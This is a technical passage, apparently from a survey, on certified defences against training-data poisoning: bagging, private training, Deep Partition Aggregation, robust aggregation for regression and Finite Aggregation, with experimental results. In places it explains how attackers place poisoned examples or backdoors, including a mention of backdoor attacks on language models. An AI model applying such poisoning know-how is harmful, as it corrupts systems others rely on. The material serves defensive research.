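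This can happen surprisingly early. In one experiment they drew 100 subsamples of 600 images each from the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST, a clothing dataset, and could not certify any of the 10,000 test outputs against ten poisoned examples. The formula gives a radius of up to 69 for the idealised ensemble with k = 600. Both results are correct. On average, an image appears in one of the 100 subsamples, but by chance a few dozen of the 60,000 appear in six or more, and the attacker can target those. Averaging over all possible draws removes this advantage. So does their own method, hash bagging, which limits how often any example can appear.

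### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jia and colleagues tested the idealised certificate with a small convolutional network on MNIST and a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With k = 100 and 1,000 base models, the certified accuracy on MNIST was 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples.

This is a strong result for models each trained on about ten images per digit, though MNIST is an unusually easy dataset. Training also takes little compute, because the 1,000 subsamples together contain 100,000 images, fewer than two copies of the training set. For their other tests, Jia and colleagues used subsamples of 30 images on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, a larger k improved accuracy without poison but made accuracy fall faster as the amount of poison grew.

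Transfer learning eases this conflict. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, converted each image into a list of features. The base models then had to learn only how to classify these features, for which 100 images were enough. Certified accuracy rose significantly. The smaller k matters so much here because, by the formula, the cap for a unanimous vote on 50,000 examples rises from 69 at k = 500 to 345 at k = 100.

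They assumed that the ImageNet network had not been poisoned, because the certificate covers only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. All base models share that network, so a poisoned example in its training data could affect every vote.

They also compared bagging with two older kinds of certificate on a smaller task, distinguishing ones from sevens in MNIST with 13,007 training images. With 50 poisoned examples, bagging with k = 50 had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, while both older methods had a certified accuracy of zero. One of these trains many models on copies of the data with randomly flipped pixels and labels. It certifies a number of changed values, which must be divided by 785 to convert it to whole images, so the comparison inevitably put it at a disadvantage. The other uses differential privacy and has since improved.

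### Certificates from differentially private training

Differential privacy is a property of randomised algorithms, originally meant to hide whether a particular person's record is in a dataset. A training algorithm is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε), plus δ. This also limits how much a single poisoned example can affect the result. The guarantee weakens if r examples are changed, and when δ = 0 the factor becomes exp(rε).

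This leads to a certificate much like the one for bagging. The defender trains many models with different random noise and takes a vote. An attack on r examples can shrink the winner's probability and increase the runner-up's by a factor of at most exp(rε) each. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction is safe as long as exp(2rε) is below 9. This covers 109 examples at ε = 0.01 but only three at ε = 0.3, the value Jia and colleagues chose for their comparison.

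The usual way to train a network privately is to draw a small random batch at each step, cap the length of each example's gradient (its contribution to the update), and add random noise to the sum. With batches of 128 from 60,000 images, an image enters about one batch in 470. But training takes thousands of steps, and over eight passes through the data each image enters about eight batches. One bad example therefore affects almost every model, and the guarantee comes from limiting how much it can change each one.

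In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) used this approach to certify individual outputs, whereas the earlier work had bounded only average accuracy. They trained 1,000 models on the full Fashion-MNIST dataset and estimated the vote shares as Jia and colleagues did. At a radius of 80, they reported a certified accuracy of 52.21%. The competing methods, which included bagging with k adjusted to give the same accuracy without poison, reached at most 27.23%.

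These figures rest on a flawed theorem. Liu and colleagues treat r poisoned examples as a single example with a higher chance of entering a batch. They calculate that chance correctly, as 1 − (1 − b)^r for a batch rate b, but they allow for only one capped gradient. If several of the examples enter the same batch, their capped gradients can add up to as much as r times the cap. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) points out the mistake and gives a corrected bound, which divides the noise strength by r. The reported radii and the lead over bagging are therefore unreliable.

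The corrected bound is very pessimistic. With 80 poisoned examples among 60,000, a batch of 128 contains at least one about 16% of the time, and the bound then assumes that the batch contains all 80. The 2026 paper also derives a sharper certificate, which weights each possible number of poisoned examples in a batch by its probability. It treats every combination of insertions and deletions separately and records the best δ for each ε, instead of using a single (ε, δ) pair. For this kind of training, the result is tight in the same sense as the bagging certificate, and it improved on the earlier analysis in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

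The paper also observes that, at the settings it uses, the noisy steps behave almost like adding plain Gaussian noise, which allows a rough comparison with bagging. For eight passes through MNIST, with noise three times the gradient cap and label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the approximation gives a radius of about 29 insertions or deletions. Bagging with k = 100 reaches 305 at the same vote shares. Doubling the number of passes would reduce the radius of 29 to about 21, because the poisoned examples can affect training on every pass. Private training may still be preferable for tasks that a model cannot learn from 100 examples, because each model is trained on the whole dataset. But the defender has to train hundreds of these models, and Liu and colleagues expect this to restrict the method to especially sensitive systems.

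Private training also combines well with noise added to the test input. The 2026 paper calculates a joint certificate for an attacker who both poisons the training data and makes a small change to the input, such as adding a faint trigger. This certificate guarantees the same answer as for clean data and the unmodified input. The bagging certificate alone covers only changes to the training data, with the input held fixed.

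There is also a theoretical reason to randomise. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who knows the test input and its true label and can change a fraction h of the n training examples. Earlier work had shown that if no available classifier fits the data perfectly, such an attacker can push the error rate of any deterministic learner close to 100%, even when h is only about 1/√n. In the simplest case, a learner sees n tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next will match the majority. The majority is usually only about √n tosses ahead, so an attacker who knows the next toss can change enough of the earlier ones to reverse the majority and make the learner wrong nearly every time.

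Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a randomised learner can keep the additional error to about √(dh), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do much better. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. Their learner picks a classifier at random, favouring those with few training errors, so a few altered examples shift its choice only slightly. This is a standard technique in differential privacy. The bound holds even if the attacker sees the random numbers in advance. However, it is of little use for neural networks, because at h = 0.1% it becomes meaningless once d reaches about 1,000, and a network's VC dimension is usually far higher. Bagging certificates do not contradict the result on deterministic learners, because they do not cover close votes. On the fair coin, the base models would split almost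 evenly and the procedure would normally abstain.

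## Voting over disjoint shards: Deep Partition Aggregation

In bagging, the number of base models trained on each example is random. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) fixes the number at one by splitting the training set into disjoint shards and training one network on each. Levine and Feizi adapted it from their earlier defence against altered test images, which takes a vote over many copies of an image, each with most of its pixels blanked out.

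### Assigning examples to shards

Suppose there are n training examples and B shards, so that the average shard contains k = n/B examples. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate a whole number from each training example with a hash function. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide this number by B and take the remainder as the shard number. With 250 shards, an image whose pixels add up to 26,135 goes to shard 135.
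3. Train one network on each shard, separately from the others.
4. Run all B networks on the test input and return the label with the most votes. In a tie, the label with the lower number wins.

An example's shard must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to shards in rotation, by order of arrival, inserting one at the front would move every later example to the next shard.

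The hash function doesn't have to be secret. An attacker who knows it can put a poisoned image in a chosen shard by brightening a few pixels, but the certificate already accounts for this. The proof also doesn't require shards of equal size, although very small ones produce poor models.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, show that the hash can also use data the attacker cannot change. They study networks of items, such as papers linked by citations, where an attacker can add or remove links but cannot change the items' features. They assign each link to a shard by the features of the two items it connects, so adding or removing one link still affects only one model.

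### Making training repeatable

The proof also requires that the same set of examples always produce the same network. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order.

Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each shard by their pixel values before training and fix the random seed. Without sorting, the same images in a different order could produce a different network. They use each shard's number as its seed because networks that share a seed tend to make the same mistakes. In one MNIST experiment with 3,000 shards, using separate seeds lowered the average accuracy of the base models from 59.3% to 57.7% but raised the ensemble's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.9%.

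Any constants used to rescale the images must also be calculated separately for each shard. The training code that Levine and Feizi built on used constants from the full training set, so they changed it.

Federated averaging, which trains a model on data spread over many devices, also uses disjoint parts of the data. But it repeatedly averages the models' weights, so a bad example on one device can affect every model, and the proof for DPA does not apply.

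### The theorem and its proof

Suppose *a* networks vote for the winning label and *b* for a rival. The largest number of insertions and deletions guaranteed not to make the rival win is ⌊(*a* − *b*)/2⌋ if a tie between them goes to the current winner, and ⌊(*a* − *b* − 1)/2⌋ if it goes to the rival. The certified radius is the smallest of these numbers over all rivals.

To prove this, suppose the attacker inserts or deletes r examples. Each belongs to one shard, so at most r shards change. Every other shard produces the same network as before, and therefore the same vote. The winner loses at most r votes and the rival gains at most r, so the gap shrinks by at most 2r. The original winner still wins if 2r is smaller than the original gap, or if 2r equals the gap and the tie-break favours the original winner.

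For example, suppose that out of 250 networks, 180 vote for "cat", 40 for "dog" and 30 for "bird". The gap between "cat" and "dog" is 140, so if 70 insertions each turn a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", both labels have 110 votes. The tie goes to the label with the lower number. If that is "cat", the radius is 70. If it is "dog", the seventieth insertion changes the output, so the radius is 69. "Bird" doesn't affect the radius, because it would need 75 insertions to tie with "cat".

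A radius of 70 covers only 35 arbitrary alterations, because each one counts as a deletion and an insertion.

### A ceiling set by the size of the shards

A unanimous vote has a gap of B, so the radius cannot exceed B/2. Since B = n/k, the certificate can cover at most a fraction 1/(2k) of the training set. This limit is 0.05% of the data with 1,000 examples per shard, 1% with 50, and 2.5% with 20. These figures are half as large for arbitrary alterations.

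A larger dataset raises the maximum number of poisoned samples that can be certified against only if the defender splits it into more shards. For example, to certify a prediction against the 250 poisoned documents of the backdoor attack on language models, a defender needs at least 500 shards, and with exactly 500 the vote must be unanimous.

### Results for insertions and deletions

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German dataset of 39,209 traffic sign photographs in 43 classes. In the table, the median radius is the largest number of insertions or deletions at which the certified accuracy is at least 50%.

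| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 500 |
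| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 50 |

On MNIST, networks trained on about two images of each digit were right only half the time, but their mistakes differed enough for the vote to be right 93.4% of the time. Small shards reduced accuracy far more on CIFAR-10. Moving from 50 to 250 shards raised the largest possible certified radius fivefold, but the median fell from 9 to 5. With 1,000 shards, the ensemble misclassified more than half of the test images even without poison, so it has no median radius.

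More shards can still be better against larger attacks. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, reran DPA on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. At 20 insertions or deletions, the certified accuracy was 34.0% with 250 shards and 19.4% with 50, but at 10 it was 44.3% with 250 and 46.4% with 50. The defender therefore has to decide before training how large an attack to prepare for.

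On the traffic-sign dataset, with 100 shards, each network trained on about nine images per class, often too few to show a sign in both good and bad light. Evening out the images' contrast before training helped considerably with 100 shards, and with 50 shards it raised the median radius from 20 to 23.

### Label flips

If an attacker can change only the labels, every base model can safely use all the images. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version, SS-DPA, first trains a network on all the images without their labels. One of the two methods they use, RotNet, trains the network to recognise how far an image is rotated, which teaches it useful visual features. Each base model then learns to turn these features into labels using only the labels in its own shard, so a flipped label still affects just one model.

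For SS-DPA, Levine and Feizi sort all the images by pixel values and assign them to shards in turn. Flipping labels doesn't change the order, though this method would be unsafe if the attacker could insert images. The shards are nearly equal in size, which makes the base models slightly more accurate on average. With 3,000 shards on MNIST, the median radius was 645 label flips, compared with 606 when using hashing.

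| Dataset | Shards | Labels per shard | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius in label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

The radius was much larger on CIFAR-10 because the models no longer had to learn visual features from 50 images. With 1,000 shards, the average accuracy of a base model rose from 23.2% to 75.8%, so the defender could use many shards and still get a wide voting margin. The gain was smaller on MNIST because networks trained on 20 images were already accurate enough.

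However, the certificate does not cover changes to the images, since altering a single image could affect the features that all base models share.

Levine and Feizi compared SS-DPA with an earlier certificate from *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020). Rosenfeld and colleagues consider a vote over classifiers that each train on the whole dataset after some labels are flipped at random. A poisoned label reaches every classifier, and the protection comes from the random flips, which partly hide it. They use linear classifiers, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the vote without training the ensemble. Their certificate is therefore also exact.

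On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues' method had a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 label flips, and SS-DPA had the same accuracy at 392. Both used features from SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, so the comparison is reasonably fair. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 645 flips for SS-DPA and fewer than 200 for Rosenfeld and colleagues' method. But they described each digit with only 30 simple statistical components, so part of the difference comes from the features.

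Levine and Feizi reduced the shards to a single label each for the task of distinguishing ones from sevens in MNIST. They grouped the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using the labels, and each model used its one label only to match the clusters to the digits. The vote was right on 95.5% of the test images, and each correct prediction had a certified radius of 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels, close to the ceiling of 50% for shards of size one. The method works only because the two clusters happen to match the two digits closely.

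Such large numbers of shards are impossible if labels are scarce. Gosch and colleagues split the labels of Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in seven classes, into 80 shards. The vote was about 40% accurate, compared with 78.8% for a single model. To counter this, they let each model extend its few labels to similar or neighbouring papers. Each model uses only the labels in its own shard, so a flipped label still affects only one model.

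### When one flip does not turn a model

The ceiling of B/2 follows from the assumption that one poisoned example is enough to change a base model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with a calculation. For each model and each label, they calculate how many training labels in the model's shard must be flipped to change its vote to that label. They then find the set of vote changes that would alter the ensemble's output with the fewest total flips.

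Suppose ten models vote for the same class, each would take 40 flips to change its vote, and that class would win a tie. The attacker has to change six votes, which takes 240 flips, so the radius is 239. Counting votes alone would give a radius of 5.

With one type of base model on CIFAR-10, ten shards certified half of the correctly classified test images against 219 label flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 shards. Levine and Feizi reached a higher figure, 392, with 1,000 shards and different base models. But a single model trained on all the data had some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, twice the ceiling for a vote over 1,000 shards. When classifying ones and sevens, a single model still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at a number of flips where the best ensemble had none.

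If the base models are robust, splitting the data can therefore weaken the guarantee. So far this is known only for label flips and fairly simple learners. The main results are for infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel methods, models that predict by comparing an input with the training examples. On CIFAR-10, the networks were linear models on top of the SimCLR features. There is no comparable calculation for deep networks trained from scratch, so the defender must use the worst-case assumption for them.

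### Compared with bagging

DPA counts the votes of the same networks it uses for prediction, so its certificate has no failure probability. Bagging's certificates have one, and Wang and colleagues point out that the risk of error builds up in a service that keeps receiving new inputs. Unlike those certificates, DPA's also holds if the attacker knows all the random seeds.

In return, the defender gives up randomised training, a small loss because fixing a seed is usually easy. A greater restriction is that the number of models times the shard size must equal the dataset size. With 60,000 images and 1,000 per shard, the defender gets 60 models, while bagging could train any number on subsamples of that size.

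The defender also loses the benefit of poisoned examples landing in the same subsample. Levine and Feizi calculate that with 50 labels per model and 60,000 in total, 200 flipped labels can reach 16.7% of the models with disjoint shards and 15.4% with random subsets. They conclude that the loss is small, but it grows with the number of flipped labels. At 600 flips, the figures are 50% and about 40%. For 100 images per model and a vote of 90% to 10%, DPA's certificate covers 240 insertions, while the idealised bagging certificate covers 353.

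DPA nevertheless did better in experiments on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 46% at 10 poisoned examples and 34% at 20, compared with less than 40% and less than 25% for methods based on random subsamples. However, the two DPA results come from different ensembles, the first with 50 shards and the second with 250. Since the formulas favour bagging at equal vote shares, DPA's lead probably reflects differences in networks and subsample sizes, as well as the certified accuracy that bagging loses by estimating the vote.

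The comparison also depends on the type of attack. On MNIST with 1,200 shards, DPA had a certified accuracy of 92.1% at 100 insertions or deletions. DPA counts altering an image as one deletion and one insertion, so 100 altered images count as 200 changes. At 200 changes its certified accuracy was 86.5%, below the 91.1% that Jia and colleagues reported for 100 alterations.

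## Medians and trimmed means for numerical outputs

Voting works for labels, but many models output numbers, such as house prices, temperatures or scores for text quality. Two base models that predict $201,000 and $202,000 nearly agree, yet a vote would count them as different answers. Bagging for regression therefore takes the mean of the base models' outputs, which gives no protection against poisoning. Suppose nine base models output 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 2.0, with a mean of 0.7. If an attacker poisons the model that outputs 0.6 so that it outputs 1,000, the mean rises to about 112, and a larger output would raise it further without limit. The same attack moves the median, the middle value, only from 0.6 to 0.7.

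### How far an attacker can move the result

If an attacker can set the outputs of r base models to any values, the jth smallest output after the attack lies between the (j − r)th and (j + r)th smallest outputs before the attack.

The upper limit holds because at least j + r of the old outputs are no larger than the old value in position j + r, and the attacker changes at most r of them. At least j outputs are therefore still no larger than that value, so the new value in position j cannot exceed it. The same argument from the other end gives the lower limit. If there is no position j + r or j − r, the attacker can move the value without limit in that direction.

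The median of nine sorted outputs is the fifth. With r = 2, it stays between the original values in positions 3 and 7, which are 0.4 and 0.8.

A trimmed mean discards the t smallest and t largest outputs and averages the rest. With t = 2 it averages positions 3 to 7, which gives 0.6. If the attacker alters two models, each of these five values can rise or fall by at most two positions, so the trimmed mean stays between 0.38, the average of positions 1 to 5, and 1.0, the average of positions 5 to 9. An attacker can reach 1.0 by making the models that output 0.1 and 0.3 output huge numbers instead. Trimming then removes the two huge numbers and keeps the 2.0 that it would otherwise have discarded.

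| Models altered | Plain mean | Mean trimmed by two at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 2 | no limit | 0.38 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 3 | no limit | no limit | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 4 | no limit | no limit | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The median tolerates changes to fewer than half of the models, while a trimmed mean that drops the t highest and t lowest outputs tolerates changes to at most t. But a single altered model can move the median further than the trimmed mean. If four models output 0, one outputs 0.5 and four output 1, altering one model can move the median from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, while the trimmed mean with t = 2 stays between 0.3 and 0.7.

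These limits count altered models, so with DPA's disjoint shards they apply directly to r insertions or deletions.

A plain mean can also be certified if the defender clips every output to a fixed range. With 1,000 models and scores from 0 to 10, ten altered models can move the mean by at most 0.1. Clipping works better for scores on a short scale than for house prices, where the range would have to span millions of dollars.

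### Trimming by output and trimming by loss

If an attacker alters at most t models, every output that remains after trimming by value, including any from an altered model, lies between the smallest and largest outputs of the unaltered models. This holds whatever the attacker does to the altered models.

Trimming by training loss, as in Werner's version of stability selection, gives no such guarantee when the models output unbounded numbers instead of votes. Suppose the attacker inserts a copy of the test input with a false target of 1,000. A flexible model can fit this example along with the rest of its shard. Its training loss is then low, so it stays in the average even though it outputs 1,000 for the test input. Other defences use the loss to discard single training examples instead of whole models. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) found that inconspicuous poison gets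 past these defences (*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*).

Statisticians used medians and trimming to improve the accuracy of ensembles long before anyone certified them. Bühlmann (2003), in *Bagging, subagging and bragging for improving some prediction algorithms*, proposed bragging, short for "bootstrap robust aggregating", which takes the median of models trained on bootstrap resamples. According to his later overview, *Bagging, Boosting and Ensemble Methods*, bragging was often slightly worse than bagging for regression trees but much better for MARS, a method that fits a curve from connected pieces. Croux, Joossens and Lemmens (2007), in *Trimmed bagging*, dropped the classifiers with the highest error on the examples left out of their own resamples. This made little difference for decision trees but improved on ordinary bagging for more stable classifiers,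 such as support vector machines.

Neither method gives a useful certificate in its original form, because one bad training example reaches most models trained on full-size resamples. If those models are fragile, it can move even their median without limit. The median does help when the base models are robust. In Werner's bagging example, a minority of the models break down and ruin the mean, but the median stays within the range of the other models' outputs.

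### Turning regression into a vote

*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) showed that a certificate for a two-label vote also works for a median. The user first chooses limits within which the output should stay. For the upper limit, each base model's output counts as a vote for "within the limit" or "above it". With an odd number of models, the median is within the limit exactly when most of the outputs are.

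If *a* of B models are within the limit, the radius is *a* − (B + 1)/2. In the example with nine outputs and an upper limit of 0.8, seven models are within the limit, so the radius is 7 − 5 = 2. DPA's formula gives the same radius for a vote of seven to two. The lower limit has its own radius, and the output's radius is the smaller of the two.

Earlier guarantees for regression either relied on assumptions, such as that the data follow a linear rule, or limited only the average error. Hammoudeh and Lowd's certificates apply to individual predictions and require neither a particular data distribution nor, for the ensembles, a particular type of base model. Four of their six methods are ensembles, two trained on disjoint subsets and two on overlapping ones, with a simple and a refined certificate for each kind of subset. The other two methods predict from the training examples nearest to the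 input.

They tested five of the methods on five regression datasets and one spam dataset. The base models were either ridge regression or boosted decision trees. A prediction counted as certified only if it was sure to stay within a set distance of the true value, so the figures measure both accuracy and stability. (In actual use the true value is unknown, and the limits have to come from the needs of the application.) The table shows the simple certificate for disjoint shards, which covers any mix of insertions and deletions:

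| Dataset | Training examples | Allowed error | Accuracy of one model trained on all the data | Shards | Certified accuracy at 1 change | Certified accuracy at more changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, Ames | 2,600 | 15% | 90.4% | 125 | 70.4% | 44.9% at 20 |
| House prices, Austin | 12,000 | 15% | 71.3% | 301 | 51.0% | 29.7% at 40 |
| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 15% | 73.6% | 501 | 77.3% | 50.7% at 150 |
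| Temperatures | 308,000 | 3 °C | 85.9% | 3,001 | 86.7% | 67.7% at 600 |
| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 3 years | 92.7% | 101 | 71.1% | 40.5% at 20 |

Splitting the data did not reduce accuracy on the diamond and temperature datasets. Each shard still had about 100 examples, which was enough for a ridge regression on these data. The Ames shards had only about 21 houses each, described by 253 features, and accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. Small shards therefore reduce accuracy much less for simple models with plenty of data than they did for networks on CIFAR-10.

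### When one deletion is not enough

The simple certificate assumes that a single change to a shard can make its model output any value. For the refined certificate, Hammoudeh and Lowd retrain each base model once for every example in its shard, leaving that example out. If all the retrained models stay within the limit, an attacker needs at least two deletions to push that base model past it. The idea resembles Mohgaonkar and colleagues' count of label flips, and it can roughly double the certified radius.

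With 51 shards on the temperature data, the simple certificate can cover at most 25 changes, while the refined one certified 76.8% of predictions against 50 deletions. Training the refined version took more than four hours on one processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for the simple version. On the Ames data with 125 shards, the refined certificate did not improve on the simple one at up to 40 deletions.

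The refined certificate covers only deletions from the dataset the defender holds. This is enough if an attacker has only inserted examples, because deleting them restores the clean dataset, but not if the attacker has also deleted or altered clean examples. The restriction applies to the paper's most prominent ensemble result, which combined the refinement with overlapping subsets and certified half of the predictions on the Ames and life expectancy data against the deletion of 1% of the training set.

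The nearest-neighbour methods use each neighbour's target value as one output instead of training base models. Hammoudeh and Lowd used about half of the training set as neighbours and predicted the median of their target values. An inserted example displaces at most one neighbour, so on the Ames data it controls one of about 1,300 values. At 80 insertions or deletions, this method certified 40.1% of predictions, compared with 0.2% for the simple certificate with 251 disjoint shards.

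Its predictions are crude, however, because they use the median price of half the houses in the dataset. Even against one change to the training data, it certified only 54.3% of predictions on the Ames data and 15.7% on the diamonds data. The implementation also rescales every feature by its range in the dataset, so the guarantee assumes that inserted examples stay within that range.

A variant uses all training examples within a fixed distance of the input instead of a fixed number of nearest neighbours. An insertion then adds a value without displacing another and moves the median by only half a position, which roughly doubles the certified radius. Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate that splitting the data among many nearest-neighbour models would roughly halve the certified radius, because the attacker would need to overcome only about half of the models.

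### How much to trim

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem, estimating the mean of a distribution from n independent samples after an attacker has altered a fraction e of them. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, prove that the trimmed mean is as good as any estimator, up to a constant factor. For a distribution with standard deviation σ, its error is at most of the order

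σ√e + σ√(log(4/a)/n)

with a probability of at least 1 − a. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, which is the unavoidable damage from the attack. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) treats the trimmed mean as one member of a wider family of estimators and recovers its optimal rate even for distributions with infinite variance.

To get this guarantee, the user must trim slightly more values from each end than the attacker has altered. With 1,000 samples, 1% of them altered, and 99% confidence, the theorem requires trimming 16 values from each end. The user therefore needs to know e, which Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback.

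The median-of-means estimator is even closer to subsample aggregation. It splits the samples into disjoint blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, so each "base model" is a mean. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (De Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) analyses it with the same limit on positions as the certificate for the median. There must be more than twice as many blocks as altered samples, which matches DPA's ceiling. The error from the attack is again of order σ√e, which is the best possible when the distribution is known only to have finite variance.

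For distributions with thin tails, trimming individual samples is more accurate than taking the median of means. Ignoring constant factors, 1% contamination adds an error of about 0.02 standard deviations to the trimmed mean and about 0.05 to the median of means. For symmetric distributions such as the normal distribution, the median of means is no less accurate than the trimmed mean.

These theorems also apply to an ensemble, with the base models' outputs as the samples. They bound the distance between the trimmed mean and the average output of a model trained on a clean shard. But they hold only with high probability, and they assume that the clean outputs are independent draws from one distribution. The certificates based on positions do not need that assumption. Neither approach corrects an error that all the base models share because their shards are too small.

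Robust aggregation usually loses little accuracy on clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the median with the mean in 20 such settings. The median was more accurate in 11, equal in four and less accurate in five. It lost at most 8.6 percentage points, for nearest neighbours on the temperature data. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) likewise found little difference between the mean, the median and the trimmed mean for ensembles on three datasets.

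*Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (Wu, Liang and Shi, 2026) measures how different amounts of trimming affect error when there is no attack. Several machines hold separate data and repeatedly send a central machine proposed corrections to a shared linear model. For each coefficient, the central machine discards the highest and lowest proposed values. On 30 simulated datasets, the average error was 0.0948 with no trimming, 0.1007 with two values trimmed from each end and 0.1011 with four. Trimming therefore raised the error by 6% to 7%, and doubling the number of values trimmed made almost no difference.

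Trimming too little did far more harm. With four attackers and only two values trimmed from each end, every fit with trimming failed, while the median stayed stable. In the main simulations, with two attackers among twelve machines, the plain mean failed in all 30 runs when the attackers sent large random numbers. When they sent values from within the honest machines' range, the plain mean had a slightly lower error than the trimmed mean, 0.130 compared with 0.139. A defender who is unsure how many models an attacker can reach therefore has good reason to trim generously or use the median.

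## Overlapping subsets, run-off votes and certificates for many outputs

DPA's ceiling on the amount of poison it can certify against rises only if the defender uses more shards, which leaves each network with less data. Several later methods try to certify robustness to more poison while keeping the amount of data per network fixed.

### Finite Aggregation

Wang and colleagues' method, Finite Aggregation, trains more networks on the same data by letting the networks' training subsets overlap. It has two settings, B and d. B has the same role as the number of shards in DPA, so each network trains on about 1/B of the data, and d is the number of networks that use each example.

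1. Split the training set into Bd small parts with a hash function.
2. Copy each part into d of Bd subsets, following a fixed pattern that gives every subset d parts.
3. Train one network on each subset and take a majority vote over all Bd networks.

With B = 3 and d = 3, nine networks each train on three of nine parts, or a third of the data. A poisoned example belongs to one part and so reaches three of the nine networks, the same share as in DPA with three shards, where it reaches one of three.

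The overlap helps because the defender knows which networks a single example can reach together. Suppose the nine networks form a circle and each part goes to three neighbours. For some test input, networks 3, 6 and 9 vote for "dog", "bird" and "deer", and the other six vote for "cat". Any three neighbours include only two "cat" voters, so one poisoned example can at most remove two votes for "cat" and add three for "dog", which gives a tie at 4. If "cat" wins ties, the radius is 1. If an attacker could pick any three networks, turning three "cat" votes into "dog" votes would make "dog" win by 4 to 3. By comparison, a vote of two to one in DPA with three shards has a radius of 0.

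The example depends on the dissenting votes being split. If networks 3, 6 and 9 had all voted for "dog", one poisoned example could have turned a vote of 6 to 3 into 4 to 5.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which DPA and Finite Aggregation have the same vote shares. Three of the six DPA networks vote for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird", so one poisoned example can produce a tie. With d = 2, Finite Aggregation has twelve networks. Six vote for "cat" and two for each of the other classes. If no part of the training data is used by two networks that vote for "cat", the worst outcome from one poisoned example is 5 votes to 4, and "cat" still wins.

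To calculate the radius, the defender scores each part by how far poisoning it could narrow the winner's lead over a particular rival. A part scores 2 for each of its networks that votes for the winner, 1 for each that votes for a third label, and 0 for each that already votes for the rival. The radius against that rival is the largest r for which the r highest scores add up to no more than the lead, or to less than the lead if the rival wins ties.

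The proof extends the one for DPA. Networks trained on no poisoned part vote as before, and in the worst case all the others vote for the rival. The scores measure how much this narrows the gap. If every part scored 2d, the rule would reduce to DPA's. No part can score more than that, so for the same vote shares the radius is never smaller than DPA's.

Finite Aggregation with d = 1 is DPA. If the copying pattern is random and d grows without limit, each example enters each subset independently with probability 1/B. This is close to the bagging used by Jia and colleagues, except that they draw a fixed number of examples with replacement.

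Finite Aggregation's certificate does not converge to the bagging certificate as d grows. For a unanimous vote with B = 600, it covers 300 changes for every d, while the bagging formula covers 414 for subsamples of the same size. Wang and colleagues add the scores as if no two poisoned parts shared a network, so they count some networks twice. A thesis by Ooi, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, avoids the double counting and gets a tighter certificate even for a single output.

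In experiments, overlap left the networks' accuracy almost unchanged and raised certified accuracy by a few percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with B = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy at 10 insertions or deletions rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gains over DPA were 3.1 points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on the traffic signs. Small values of d made little difference, and with d = 3 some results were slightly worse than DPA's.

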